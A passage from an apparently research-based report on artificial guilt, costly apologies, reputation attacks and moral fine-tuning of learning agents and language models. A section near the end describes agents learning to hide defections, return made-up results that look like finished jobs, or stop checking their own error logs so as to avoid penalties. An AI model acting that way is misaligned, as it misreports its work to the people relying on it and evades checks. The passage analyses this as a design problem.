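A price equal to b avoids this problem. It is always above c, and it leaves the victim as well off as if the other agent had helped. For A and B, k is then 2, which is also the price at which apologisers with agreements held 75% of the population in the results by Han and colleagues. Deliberately skipping B's job and paying would then benefit A only on nights when running the job would cost A more than it was worth to B.

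The obvious **payment** is money, but other transfers work too. In the *From Apology to Action* experiment (2026), language-model agents could attach a transfer of penalty points to an apology. Lenaerts and colleagues suggest that any measurable penalty that counts against an agent's goals would do, such as a lower reputation with its user or with other agents. Losing reputation can deter defection, but it does not compensate the victim, so the pair would lose k with every mistake. It also works only if the reputation matters to the agent or its owner.

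A and B could compensate each other with computing time. If A runs one extra job for B, A loses 1 unit and B gains 2, so B gets back all that it lost. But A's loss is exactly c, the unit it saved by defecting. Deliberate defection becomes unprofitable only if A must do at least slightly more than one make-up job.

In larger groups, members can also respond to a defection by expelling the defector. In *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues compared expulsion with payment in repeated group games. Cooperators preferred to expel members briefly or not at all, unless expulsion was very cheap and there were no fines. A cooperative society survived only if defectors paid to repair the damage right after causing it.

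In all of these models, every wrong has the same price, but real failures differ in how much harm they do. Lenaerts and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model how serious an offence is, whether it was intentional, or how well the offender behaved before. If A's disk failure destroyed a week of B's work, a payment of 2 would leave B with most of the loss. The agents could instead tie the price to the recorded damage, but B would then gain by overstating it, so they would need to measure it without relying on B's word.

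## Keeping fake apologies from paying

Apologising defectors lose out under an agreement with a fixed price once k is above c. Without an agreement, there is no fixed price, so the victim has to decide whether to believe an apology. Suppose A fails to run B's job and sends a message of regret. A may have had another full disk, or it may intend to fail B again tomorrow and send the same message. Rosenstock and O'Connor built their model to find out when the second kind of agent, the faker, can prosper.

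### Why a faker pays more than a sincere agent

The model uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, an error rate of 1 in 100 moves, and five strategies. Four are familiar: the plain cooperator, the plain defector, the grim trigger and the guilt-prone agent, which apologises for its accidents and forgives anyone who apologises. The fifth, the faker, defects in every round and apologises each time.

A guilt-prone agent always believes another's sincere apology. It believes a fake one with probability q, and if it detects a fake, it stops cooperating for the rest of the encounter. In the basic model, every apology, whether sincere or fake, reduces its sender's payoff by k.

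A faker loses points for apologising far more often than a guilt-prone agent does. In an encounter with 20 expected rounds, a guilt-prone agent defects by accident 0.2 times on average, so at k = 0.4 it loses an average of 0.08 points by apologising. A faker whose partner always believes it apologises after all 20 rounds and loses 8 points.

A faker also gains less from apologising. A guilt-prone culprit can expect about 38 further points from renewed cooperation if it apologises, or about 19 from mutual defection if it stays silent. A faker gets one more round of exploitation and then has to make another costly apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare two people who have each stolen a cupcake. The one who wants a long and friendly relationship with the cupcake maker has much more to gain from a costly apology than the one who will steal again tomorrow.

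### A simplified case without accidents

The balance between price and believability is easiest to see in a simplified version of the model. It has the same payoffs and w = 0.95, but no accidents. In this version, a faker stops apologising once its partner no longer believes it. Two guilt-prone agents never need to apologise, and each can expect 40 points.

A faker that meets a guilt-prone agent gets 3 − k points in the first round. If the victim believes the apology, the next round is a repeat of the first. If not, both defect from then on, which is worth 20 points to the faker provided that there is a next round. The faker's expected total, V, is therefore

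V = 3 − k + 0.95[qV + 20(1 − q)],

which gives

V = (3 − k + 19(1 − q)) / (1 − 0.95q).

Faking fails when V is below 40, and this happens when

k > 1 − 19(1 − q).

The 1 is the faker's gain from defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating. The other term is the faker's expected loss from being disbelieved, which is the chance that the victim doesn't believe it multiplied by 1 point for each of the 19 further rounds it could expect.

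| Believability q | Faker's total if apologies are free | Price at which faking fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.8 | fails even at 0 |
| 0.9 | 33.8 | fails even at 0 |
| 0.95 | 40.5 | above 0.05 |
| 1 | 60 | above 1 |

A victim can thus be a poor judge of sincerity and still be safe. Even if it falls for nine fakes out of ten, the faker loses more from the tenth than it gained from the others. But this protection depends on a long relationship. With only 5 expected rounds, free fakes succeed once victims believe more than three quarters of them, and with 2.5 expected rounds, one third is enough. In the full model, too, longer encounters lower the price that guilt-prone agents need to resist fakers.

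### How many sincere agents it takes

These limits apply when a rare faker enters a population that is almost entirely guilt-prone. In a mixed population, guilt-prone agents also lose many points to fakers, because a victim who believes a fake apology earns nothing in the next round. The table shows how large a share of the population must be guilt-prone for guilt-prone agents to earn more than fakers, if those are the only two strategies. It uses the simplified case and assumes that two fakers apologise to each other once and then give up.

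| Believability q | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.95 | never | 87% | 73% |
| 1 | never | never | never |

At q = 0.9, a price isn't needed to keep out a single faker, but it reduces the number of sincere agents needed to get started. This helps explain why the best price in the simulations was higher than stability alone required.

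Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations to estimate basins of attraction with every strategy except the grim trigger. They set w at 0.95 and had each apology deduct between 0.005 and 1 points from the agent making it. Each population ended up either entirely guilt-prone or entirely defecting. The guilt-prone basin was largest with a deduction of 0.4 at q = 0.95, and with a deduction of 0.2 at q = 0.9. At the lower values of q, increasing the deduction always shrank the basin, because guilt-prone agents lost points to deter fakers who were already failing. Making apologies harder to fake enlarged the basin at every deduction tested.

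A designer who can either improve detection or make agents give up more when they apologize should therefore start with detection. Better detection reduces what fakers gain without taking anything from honest agents, although the model leaves out the resources that detection uses.

### Why defection stays stable

Universal defection remains a possible outcome for every combination of k and q. In a population of defectors, nobody accepts apologies, so their cost and how convincing they are make no difference. Without accidents, a lone guilt-prone agent does as badly there as a lone grim trigger, and apologizing could only lower its total.

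The model therefore gives no reason to expect guilt to spread from a few agents. In the simplified case, guilt-prone agents need a starting share of about 5%, the same as grim triggers, if defectors are their only rivals. If they also face believable fakers, they need a larger share.

Fakers do not last either. In a population of fakers, a plain defector does just as well without giving up any payoff to apologise, so defectors take over and eventually nobody apologises.

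Rosenstock and O'Connor find that when apologizing lowers an agent's payoff only slightly, adding the grim trigger strategy helps guilt-prone agents, because the agents using it punish fakers and defectors. When apologizing lowers the payoff a lot, the grim trigger does so well that it takes over populations that would otherwise have become guilt-prone.

### Charging fakers more

A victim that suspects a fake apology could require the apologizer to give up more before accepting it. Rosenstock and O'Connor represent this with two amounts, c for guilt-prone agents and d for fakers. Their text defines c as at least as large as d, which would require no more of fakers than of guilt-prone agents, but the explanation that follows and the figures use d ≥ c.

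With q at 0.95, they tested two series of payoff deductions for apologizing. In the first, sincere agents lost 0 and fakers lost between 0.01 and 0.9. In the second, sincere agents lost 0.2 and fakers lost between 0.21 and 0.9. In both series, guilt became more likely to evolve as the deduction for fake apologies increased. It generally became less likely when sincere agents had a deduction too. Ideally, sincere agents would lose nothing by apologizing and all others would lose a lot, but an agent that could reliably tell them apart would hardly need the deductions.

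### Apology as a costly signal

Economists and biologists call this a signalling problem. A message is informative only if the senders who deserve trust are more willing to send it than those who don't. In *Apologies as Signals*, Ho (2012) applied this idea to apologies between partners who are uncertain about each other. The theory predicts more apologies in long relationships, early in relationships and between well-matched partners.

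Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, list three conditions that allow apologies to separate good partners from bad ones. Good partners may lose less by apologising, gain more from continuing the relationship, or fail in different situations than bad partners do. The first two correspond to the faker's greater loss from apologising and the sincere agent's greater gain from renewed cooperation. The third suggests that, for software, the circumstances of a failure can also serve as evidence. A's apologies deserve more trust if its failures coincide with disk errors than if its failures coincide with B's most expensive jobs.

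A short calculation by Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, gives a range of prices that only sincere apologisers will pay. If one act of exploitation earns b_e and each round of cooperation earns b_c, the range is

b_e < k < b_c · w/(1 − w).

To deter exploiters without deterring sincere agents, an apology must require giving up more than an exploiter gains from exploiting the victim once and less than a sincere agent expects to gain from future rounds. In the overnight exchange with w = 0.95, exploitation earns 2 and cooperation earns 1 per round, so this amount, k, must lie between 2 and 19.

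The lower limit is twice the value of c because it marks the price above which an agent does better to cooperate than to keep defecting and apologising. At a price between 1 and 2, however, an agent that will defect in any case still gains from apologising, because the next exploitation is worth more than the price. A designer who expects owners to switch to the most profitable strategy can therefore use the lower limit, but needs the higher one if an apology must prove good intentions as soon as it is made.

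### Whether people respond to the price

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested the theory on students in Japan. In one experiment, 42 participants were told that a partner, who was fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and left them 200. All then received the same written apology. Half believed the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, and half believed it was free. Seven of the 21 who received a free apology sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received a costly one. The 500 yen would have gone to the experimenters, so the victims were not reacting to compensation.

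A follow-up study using written scenarios suggests that the sacrifice has to be deliberate. Participants rated an apology as more sincere if the offender had waited an hour to deliver it, but not if a train accident had stranded the offender for an hour. By the same logic, B should learn nothing about A's intentions from a penalty that A would have incurred anyway.

Other experiments give weaker support. *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, a later scenario study by Ohtsubo and Higuchi, failed to replicate an earlier pattern in how cost and intention combine. It also found that cost does more to make an apology seem sincere than to secure forgiveness, which is what matters for restoring cooperation.

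*On the Acceptance of Apologies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2010) studied apologies that people had good reason to fake. Two players took turns, and each could give up 40 points to hand the other 120 by answering a quiz question correctly. If the second player answered wrongly after the first had answered correctly, the first could not tell whether this was ignorance or greed. The second player could send a message, and the first could then pay to deduct some of the second player's points. Another treatment had no quiz, so every refusal was clearly intentional.

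| Situation | Victims who punished after an apology | Victims who punished after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, free messages | 48% | 65% |
| Quiz, messages cost 5 points | 58% | 79% |
| No quiz, so clearly intentional | 71% | 57% |

When players could not send messages, 52% of victims in the quiz game punished. An apology therefore mainly spared offenders the extra punishment that victims gave for silence. Only about seven of the 44 offences in the last row's treatment led to an apology, so that row is weak evidence against apologising for deliberate harm.

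Offenders apologised after 41% of offences when they could be punished and after 9% when they could not. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that fear of punishment prompted most apologies, and that the second player in the quiz game earned the most by answering wrongly on purpose and then offering a fake apology, even though humans judged the apologies.

Costly apologies were no more credible than free ones in this experiment, perhaps because offenders paid only 5 points after saving 40, which was too little to distinguish sincere offenders from insincere ones. In the Japanese experiment, an apology cost 500 yen, more than the 300 yen that the partner had gained over an equal split.

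### Repeated apologies to Uber passengers

The largest test took place outside the laboratory, when Halperin and colleagues studied 1.5 million passengers of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017. Passengers entered the experiment after a trip that ran much later than Uber had estimated, generally by 10 to 15 minutes or more. Each of the eight groups received one of three kinds of apology email or no apology, and either a $5 coupon or no coupon. Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber, one of them as its chief economist.

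The coupon on its own raised spending over the next week by about 1.5%, after subtracting the discount. A coupon with a basic apology had the same effect. An apology without a coupon had no significant effect in the first week, and by the 84th day its effect was slightly negative. Passengers opened only about 30% of the emails, so the evidence that a written apology has little value is weaker than the evidence that a coupon helps.

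Some passengers had a second or third late trip, and Uber apologised again to a random half of them. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. A third apology reduced spending, compared with passengers who had three late trips but only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues explain this by treating an apology as a promise to do better, which the next late trip breaks.

In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, a faker's tenth apology is as believable as its first. A software victim could instead count apologies and stop accepting them after a fixed number. In the simplified case with free and fully believable apologies, a victim that accepts only one limits a persistent faker to 23.9 points. Faking would still score lower than cooperating even if the victim accepted 12.

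An agent can exploit the limit by defecting deliberately until it uses up its allowance and then cooperating, gaining up to 1 point per defection. Deducting more than 1 point for each apology removes that gain. Honest agents would rarely reach even a strict limit. With an error rate of 1 in 100, an agent has about a 2% chance of making more than one mistake in 20 rounds.

### What fails when text is free and identities are replaceable

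Many people dislike lying, which gives some protection against fake apologies. Utikal (2013) compared honest and fake apologies in the laboratory and found that people sent fewer fake ones and worded them differently. Victims were also less likely to forgive after a fake apology.

Software need not have this reluctance. A program can send the same text after an accident and after a deliberate defection, so a victim that judges by wording alone will believe both equally. In the simplified case, q is then 1, and faking fails only if the price is above 1. A program also has no equivalent of the hour of waiting that impressed the Japanese students, unless it gives up something its owner values.

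Memory still works, but only while the faker keeps the same identity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) gives the standard names for the relevant attacks. "Oscillation" means building up a reputation and then exploiting it, possibly repeatedly, which is close to what a faker does. "Whitewashing" means abandoning an identity that has a bad record and starting again with a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the incentives of an AI agent that can build a valuable reputation but can also abandon its identity.

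Whitewashing, or taking a new identity to escape a bad record, lets a defector avoid apologising, however many points an apology would deduct. Suppose new identities are free, newcomers get full trust, and another victim is always available. A defector can then change its name after every round and earn 3 points each time, or 60 over 20 expected rounds. If each new identity deducts f points, the total falls to 60 − 20f, so cooperation earns more only if f is above 1. A culprit will always choose whichever loses it fewer points, apologising or changing its name, so raising the apology penalty k above f achieves nothing.

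One response is to distrust newcomers. Established agents could, for example, defect in their first round with any newcomer while requiring the newcomer to cooperate. An agent that changes its name after each defection would then alternate between 0 and 3 points, averaging 1.5, less than the 2 it would get from steady cooperation. But honest newcomers would also lose 2 points with every new partner, and in a market where agents meet only a few times, that may be most of what they could have gained.

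### Records, deposits and verified owners

A public record would let newcomers bring their reputation with them, provided they cannot write it themselves. In a Sybil attack, one owner creates many identities that vouch for each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for signs of such attacks in ERC-8004, a decentralised system in which AI agents register and receive reviews. Based on shared funding sources, the study flagged 73.5% of reviewers on the Ethereum blockchain, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base. Many agents had no valid reviews left once the researchers removed those from flagged reviewers.

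Payments are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 million payments involving AI agents to rate service providers by how closely they are linked to providers a buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. This was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

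Even a record of payments can make a fake apology look real. If A's owner also controls the supposed victim, compensation only moves money between the owner's accounts, and A builds a history of making amends at almost no cost. Having A make a payment that goes to nobody avoids this, but leaves real victims uncompensated. It is better to count only apologies to victims whose owners are demonstrably independent of A's owner.

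Deposits address whitewashing more directly, because an agent that changes its name after a defection loses the money. The deposit should be at least k, or a culprit would rather abandon it than apologise. The deposit also has to stay locked until B has had time to check the result of its job. An honest agent eventually gets its deposit back, whereas newcomers don't get back the points they lose when established agents distrust them.

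Verified ownership would link an agent's past to whoever runs it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified, accountable person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. B could then add up the failures and apologies of all of A's sister agents, and a limit on accepted apologies could apply to each owner rather than each name.

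Even when partners know who owns an agent, the owner can change its program. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address the replacement of an agent's code. A's owner could build a good record with a guilt-prone program and then install a faker under the same name. If partners can tell that the code has changed, they could treat the new version as a partial newcomer and accept fewer apologies from it at first. A deposit offers some protection even when they can't tell, because the owner loses the money whichever program defects.

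## Training guilt into learning agents

In the models discussed so far, agents follow fixed strategies that designers write or owners copy from each other. Many artificial agents instead learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward. To build guilt into such an agent, a designer subtracts a penalty from the reward each time the agent does something counted as wrong. The agent still has to learn from the penalty to change its behaviour.

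Unlike the agents in the evolutionary models, a learning agent comes to expect the guilt penalty and may avoid whatever causes it, so guilt can act as a deterrent. The agent usually has to learn what triggers the penalty by doing wrong many times during training.

A designer can also train agents to have a trait that would die out under competition, because the designer alone decides what earns reward. Competition returns when operators compare the finished agents and keep the ones that earn the most.

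### What a penalty does to the basic game

The table shows an agent's reward for one round of the prisoner's dilemma under two possible penalties, one that works like social guilt and one that works like non-social guilt.

| What the agent does and meets | No penalty | Penalty for defecting on a cooperator | Penalty for every defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
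| Defects on a cooperator | 3 | 3 − γ | 3 − γ |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects on a defector | 1 | 1 | 1 − γ |

If γ is above 1, penalising only defection on a cooperator makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because defecting on a defector still earns 1 and cooperating with one earns 0. An agent does better to cooperate only if it expects its partner to cooperate with a probability above 1/γ, which is two thirds at γ = 1.5 and one fifth at γ = 5. Two agents that start training by choosing at random will therefore tend towards cooperation if γ is above 2. If γ is between 1 and 2, they will tend towards defection, even though the penalty is large enough to sustain cooperation once it is established.

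A penalty above 1 for every defection removes this difficulty, because cooperating is then better whatever the partner does. But a partner without the penalty can defect in every round and earn 3 points each time, while the guilty agent earns nothing.

Some ways of getting learning agents to cooperate leave their rewards unchanged. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies selfish agents that gradually adjust their strategies to earn more. From many starting points, such agents end up always defecting, but a population whose members learn at different speeds can avoid that outcome.

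### Guilt about being ahead

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, avoided having to list which actions are wrong. They penalised unequal results instead. In a group of N agents, agent i receives the reward

u_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where r_i is what the agent has just earned, the sums run over the other agents, and e is a running total of an agent's earnings in which older earnings gradually fade. The α term resembles envy, because it grows when others are ahead. The β term resembles guilt, because it grows when the agent itself is ahead. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of imitation.)

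The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even a β this small can have a large effect, because the penalty recurs for as long as the lead lasts. If the running total fades by 5% per step, an agent that eats one more apple than everyone else loses 0.05 points immediately and about 1 point in total, which cancels out an apple worth 1 point.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two video games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, while those that stay can eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 points from another.

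| Term added to the reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | poor results for the group | poor results for the group |
| Guilt-like (β) | two of the five agents regularly clean, and the group earns a lot | a small improvement when all five agents have the term |
| Envy-like (α) | no improvement | a much larger improvement, even when only one agent has the term |

Guilt suits Cleanup because the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead is to remove waste, which creates apples for the others. Harvest requires restraint instead, and the guilt signal there is noisy because it depends on the rapidly changing arrangement of apples. Envy works in Harvest because envious agents fine those who take too much, although the fines destroy a large part of what the group earns.

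The benefit also disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. In both games, the damage from selfish behaviour appears long after the act, so agents have trouble connecting the two, and a prompt penalty gives them an early warning. In the overnight exchange of computing time, a designer should therefore apply the penalty as soon as A fails to run B's job, without waiting for B to retaliate.

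The main weakness is that the guilt-like term works only when most of the group has it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Being ahead is also a poor measure of wrongdoing. An agent would feel guilty after good luck, but would feel nothing after a failure that left it and its partner equally badly off.

### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) rewarded and penalised actions as well as outcomes. In each of 100 runs per pairing, two agents played 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each move in each situation, here defined by both players' previous moves. For every agent except the selfish one, a moral reward replaced the points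 from the game.

| What the agent's reward depends on | Against its own kind | Against a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points (selfish) | both defect | both defect |
| A penalty of 5 for defecting after the partner cooperated | both cooperate | it cooperates and the other defects, in every run |
| A bonus of 5 for each cooperative move | both cooperate | it cooperates and the other defects, in every run |
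| Both players' points added together | both cooperate | it cooperates and the other defects, in every run |
| How equal the two players' points are | both defect in half of the runs | both defect |

Only the agent rewarded for equality avoided exploitation, because mutual defection gives both players equal points. It also took longer to learn, and in longer runs it gradually began cooperating with agents that had the same reward.

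The second row is surprising, since an agent isn't penalized for defecting on a defector. Cooperating and defecting were probably tied in the agents' estimates. These agents had no reward except the penalty, so after a partner's defection they got zero for either move. As long as they could avoid the penalty later, their estimates for both moves stayed at zero, and the choice depended on how the program broke ties. If the designer had also counted the game's points, defecting on a defector would have earned 1 more than cooperating.

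### The same penalty in a language model

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that untrained language-model agents often abandon moral behaviour when it lowers their payoff. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried to change this by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, because many agents will have to run on cheap individual devices.

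The model played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' previous moves, and an instruction to choose the move that would achieve the highest score. The moves had neutral labels, and the game's name never appeared. The penalty was 3 for defecting after the partner had cooperated and 6 for an answer that was not a valid move. Each version of the training lasted 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over five runs. The table shows what the model learned when its partner played tit-for-tat.

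| Reward during fine-tuning | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | to defect |
| Only the penalty | to avoid betraying a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and to prefer cooperation in general |
| Both players' points added together | to cooperate |
| Its own points and the penalty | to cooperate about half the time, while avoiding betrayal of a cooperator |

The last row fits the analysis of the basic game, in which a penalty for betrayal leaves both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria. Tennant and colleagues got similar results when they trained two models against each other, but with slightly more defection in the last two rows.

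Guilt may be less necessary than the first row suggests. Steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1, so the model trained on its own points did badly even at earning points for itself. It seems to have learned mainly from the immediate payoff. A learner that took later rounds into account could have cooperated with tit-for-tat without guilt.

After training, the models played against an opponent that moved at random. The model trained only on the penalty mostly defected after the opponent defected, whereas the Q-learning agents with the same kind of penalty had kept cooperating with a selfish partner. The penalty favours neither response. A designer who wants an agent to resist exploitation should therefore reward that explicitly rather than rely on what the agent learns to do when both options are equally rewarded.

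### Why this penalty does not teach contrition

Even perfectly obedient agents can get into a feud. Suppose that A and B each cooperate after the other has cooperated and defect after the other has defected. If A then defects once by accident, B defects in the next round, A defects in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting unless another accident occurs.

| Round | A | B | Who incurs the penalty |
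|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by accident | cooperates | A |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | nobody |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | nobody |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | nobody |

The agents fall into the tit-for-tat feud again, and after the first round neither has any guilt that might end it. The penalty depends only on the partner's last move, so A can defect without guilt after B retaliates, even though B's retaliation was justified.

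To teach contrition, the designer could base the penalty on standing, the record that contrite tit-for-tat uses. A would then incur a penalty in round 3 for defecting on a partner whose defection was justified. The agent would also need its standing as an input, or it could not tell when the penalty applies. During training, the designer should make some of the agent's moves fail at random, so it has accidents to learn from.

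### Carrying the lesson to other situations

Tennant and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on four other two-player games, with new labels for the moves. The model trained on the penalty almost never betrayed a cooperator in any of them. In one of the games, however, mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so an agent that follows the norm with a cooperative partner leaves both players with the lower payoff.

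The evidence for transfer beyond games of this kind is mixed. *Pedagogical Games*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%. This happened only when the training games were repeated public goods games, in which each member's contribution benefits the whole group, and when their difficulty matched the model's abilities. Training on pairwise games of reciprocity, the family that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not have this effect. Designers should therefore not expect two-player training to be enough to make guilt influence an agent's conduct outside the exchange it was trained on.

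Another way to train a model is to show it the right choices directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated what a selfish agent and a morally motivated agent would each do in a prisoner's dilemma with sequential moves, then fine-tuned the GPT-4o model on those choices. The model can learn the rule without first doing wrong, but the designer must be able to calculate the right choice for every training example.

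*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing the action that a particular ethical theory favours in written moral dilemmas. The training shifted its choices on unfamiliar dilemmas towards utilitarianism or duty-based ethics, but was ineffective for virtue ethics, which its choices already tended to follow. Choosing the right answer to a dilemma is easier than repeatedly giving up points to a competitor.

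### Guilt about letting someone down

Economists define guilt differently, in terms of what the other person expected. In *Guilt in Games* (2007), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg model a player who dislikes leaving another player with less than that player expected. The first player's utility falls by θ for each point of disappointment they cause.

In the 3, 2, 1, 0 game, suppose B expects A to cooperate with probability x. Whichever move B makes, it gets 2 more points if A cooperates, so if A defects, B gets 2x points less than it expected. A gains 1 point by defecting but loses 2θx to guilt, so it cooperates if it believes that 2θx is above 1. With θ = 1, A cooperates if it thinks B considers A's cooperation more likely than not.

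This definition handles some cases better than a count of defections. If A has warned B that A's machine will be down tonight, B doesn't expect help and A has no reason to feel guilty. But A has to estimate what B expects, and B can take advantage of that by saying it is counting on A's help even when it intends to defect. If A believes this, A will feel guilty about refusing.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained agents with a similar penalty but used a lottery's average payout instead of the partner's expectation. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery with a separate draw for each. If an agent chooses the lottery and its partner receives less than the average, the agent loses w points for each point of the shortfall.

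Mehta and Shah estimated w from data on 40 people who rated their happiness during a similar task. After a partner's bad result, participants' happiness fell by an estimated 1.118 points more when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had.

| Guilt weight w | Agents' safe choices | Average total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 |

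People made the safe choice 48% of the time, so the weight derived from human data gave the closest match. This match is weak support for the method. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt. The estimate also measures happiness per bad result, whereas w multiplies points in a game, and the two scales may not correspond. Safe choices rose with every increase in w, and the study tested no value above the human-derived weight. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once.

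The lottery is not a prisoner's dilemma, and matching human choices is a different goal from sustaining cooperation. The agents whose choices were closest to people's had the lowest total return.

### Training agents to apologise and forgive

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built forgiving agents with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. The agents start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and try to return to mutual cooperation after a conflict. Training them requires only a modified form of self-play, the practice of training an agent against copies of itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed mathematically and in experiments that such agents can maintain cooperation.

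None of the guilt-trained agents above can send an apology. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the field, describes research on apologies by AI systems as "still in its infancy". The Act-Assess-Apologise method by Harland and colleagues is a rare example of a learning agent designed to apologise. The agent acts, assesses whether a human user disliked a side effect of its action, and if so apologises and adjusts its behaviour. Because the agent apologises to a person whose wishes it is meant to serve, the method addresses a different problem from apology between agents with competing interests, where the sender may fake an apology or the recipient may exploit it.

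A designer training competing agents to apologise would need to be careful about what to reward. Suppose an agent incurs the penalty γ for defecting on a cooperator and gets a bonus for apologising afterwards. Defecting and apologising then yields 3 − γ plus the bonus, while cooperating yields 2. If the bonus is larger than γ − 1, the agent learns to defect so that it can collect the bonus for apologising.

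It would be safer to let the penalty continue until the agent makes amends. At w = 0.95, an agent that loses 0.2 points in every round after an offence can expect to lose 3.8 points over the rest of the encounter. It therefore has a reason to apologise if the points it gives up by doing so, k, are below 3.8, and deliberate defection stays unprofitable if k is above 1. Experiments would have to test whether agents learn this.

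The reward should also depend on what the agent does next, not on the wording of its message. *From Apology to Action* found that a language model's apology was only limited evidence that the model would cooperate afterward.

### When the penalty measures the wrong thing

An agent that learns to reduce a penalty for detected harm can do so by causing less harm or by making harm harder to detect. Suppose γ = 2 and every open defection leads to a penalty, while hiding a defection lowers the chance of a penalty to 1 in 10.

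| What the agent does to a cooperator | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 |
| Defects openly | 1 |
| Defects and hides it | 2.8, minus the cost of hiding |

The agent will learn to hide its defections unless hiding loses it more than 0.8 points. Raising γ to 5 lowers that threshold only to 0.5, and it also increases the advantage of hiding over defecting openly. In the overnight exchange, A might learn to return made-up results that look like a finished job. If the penalty depended on A's own error log, A might learn to stop checking its disk.

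In a simulation, the designer knows what happened and can penalise even hidden harm. That is a good reason to train guilt before the agent is deployed, when the penalty does not have to rely on reports and logs. If training continues after deployment, the designer should base the penalty on evidence the agent cannot alter, such as an independent check of the results.

An agent can also learn a shortcut that happens to match the rule during training. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the language model rewarded for its own points looked very moral and the morally trained models looked worse, because the models kept choosing the labels they had learned to choose. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table had a similar effect. With new labels in the usual order, however, the models behaved much as they had in training,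 so they had learned more than which label to choose.

### When operators choose agents by what they earn

Because γ exists only in the training reward, an operator who compares finished agents by their points in the game does not count it. The upper limits on γ from the evolutionary models therefore no longer apply, and the comparison depends on how many points the agent's behaviour gains or loses.

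An agent that cooperates unconditionally always loses by this standard, because a defector with the same partners earns 1 more point per round. Operators who copy the most profitable agent will therefore eventually eliminate guilt. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) reports a similar decline among simulated agents that reproduced but did not learn. The most self-sacrificing behaviour disappeared because agents that showed it were more likely to die and so had fewer offspring.

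Guilt-trained agents that retaliate are more durable. In encounters of 20 rounds without errors, they behave like tit-for-tat and out-earn defectors once they make up about 5% of the population. But a selfish agent that plans ahead would also cooperate in such encounters. Only the guilt-trained agent still cooperates when nobody can punish a defection, as in a one-off deal or the last job before a contract ends, and this loses its operator 1 point each time. Selection by earnings therefore works against guilt in situations where nothing else would prevent defection.

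An operator may not need to replace a guilty agent to get one that defects. Gemma2-2b-it learned to defect within 1,000 episodes of training on its own points, and an operator could train a guilty model further in the same way. Tennant and colleagues tested retraining only in the other direction, switching the model from its own points to a moral reward. After 500 episodes of each, the model had partly given up defecting, and in later tests it behaved much like models that had received only moral training.

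Guilt has a better chance if agents that have it mostly deal with each other. Suppose a fraction r of each agent's encounters is with its own kind and the rest are random. Unconditional cooperators then earn 2r − 1 more points per round than defectors, so they do better if r is above one half.

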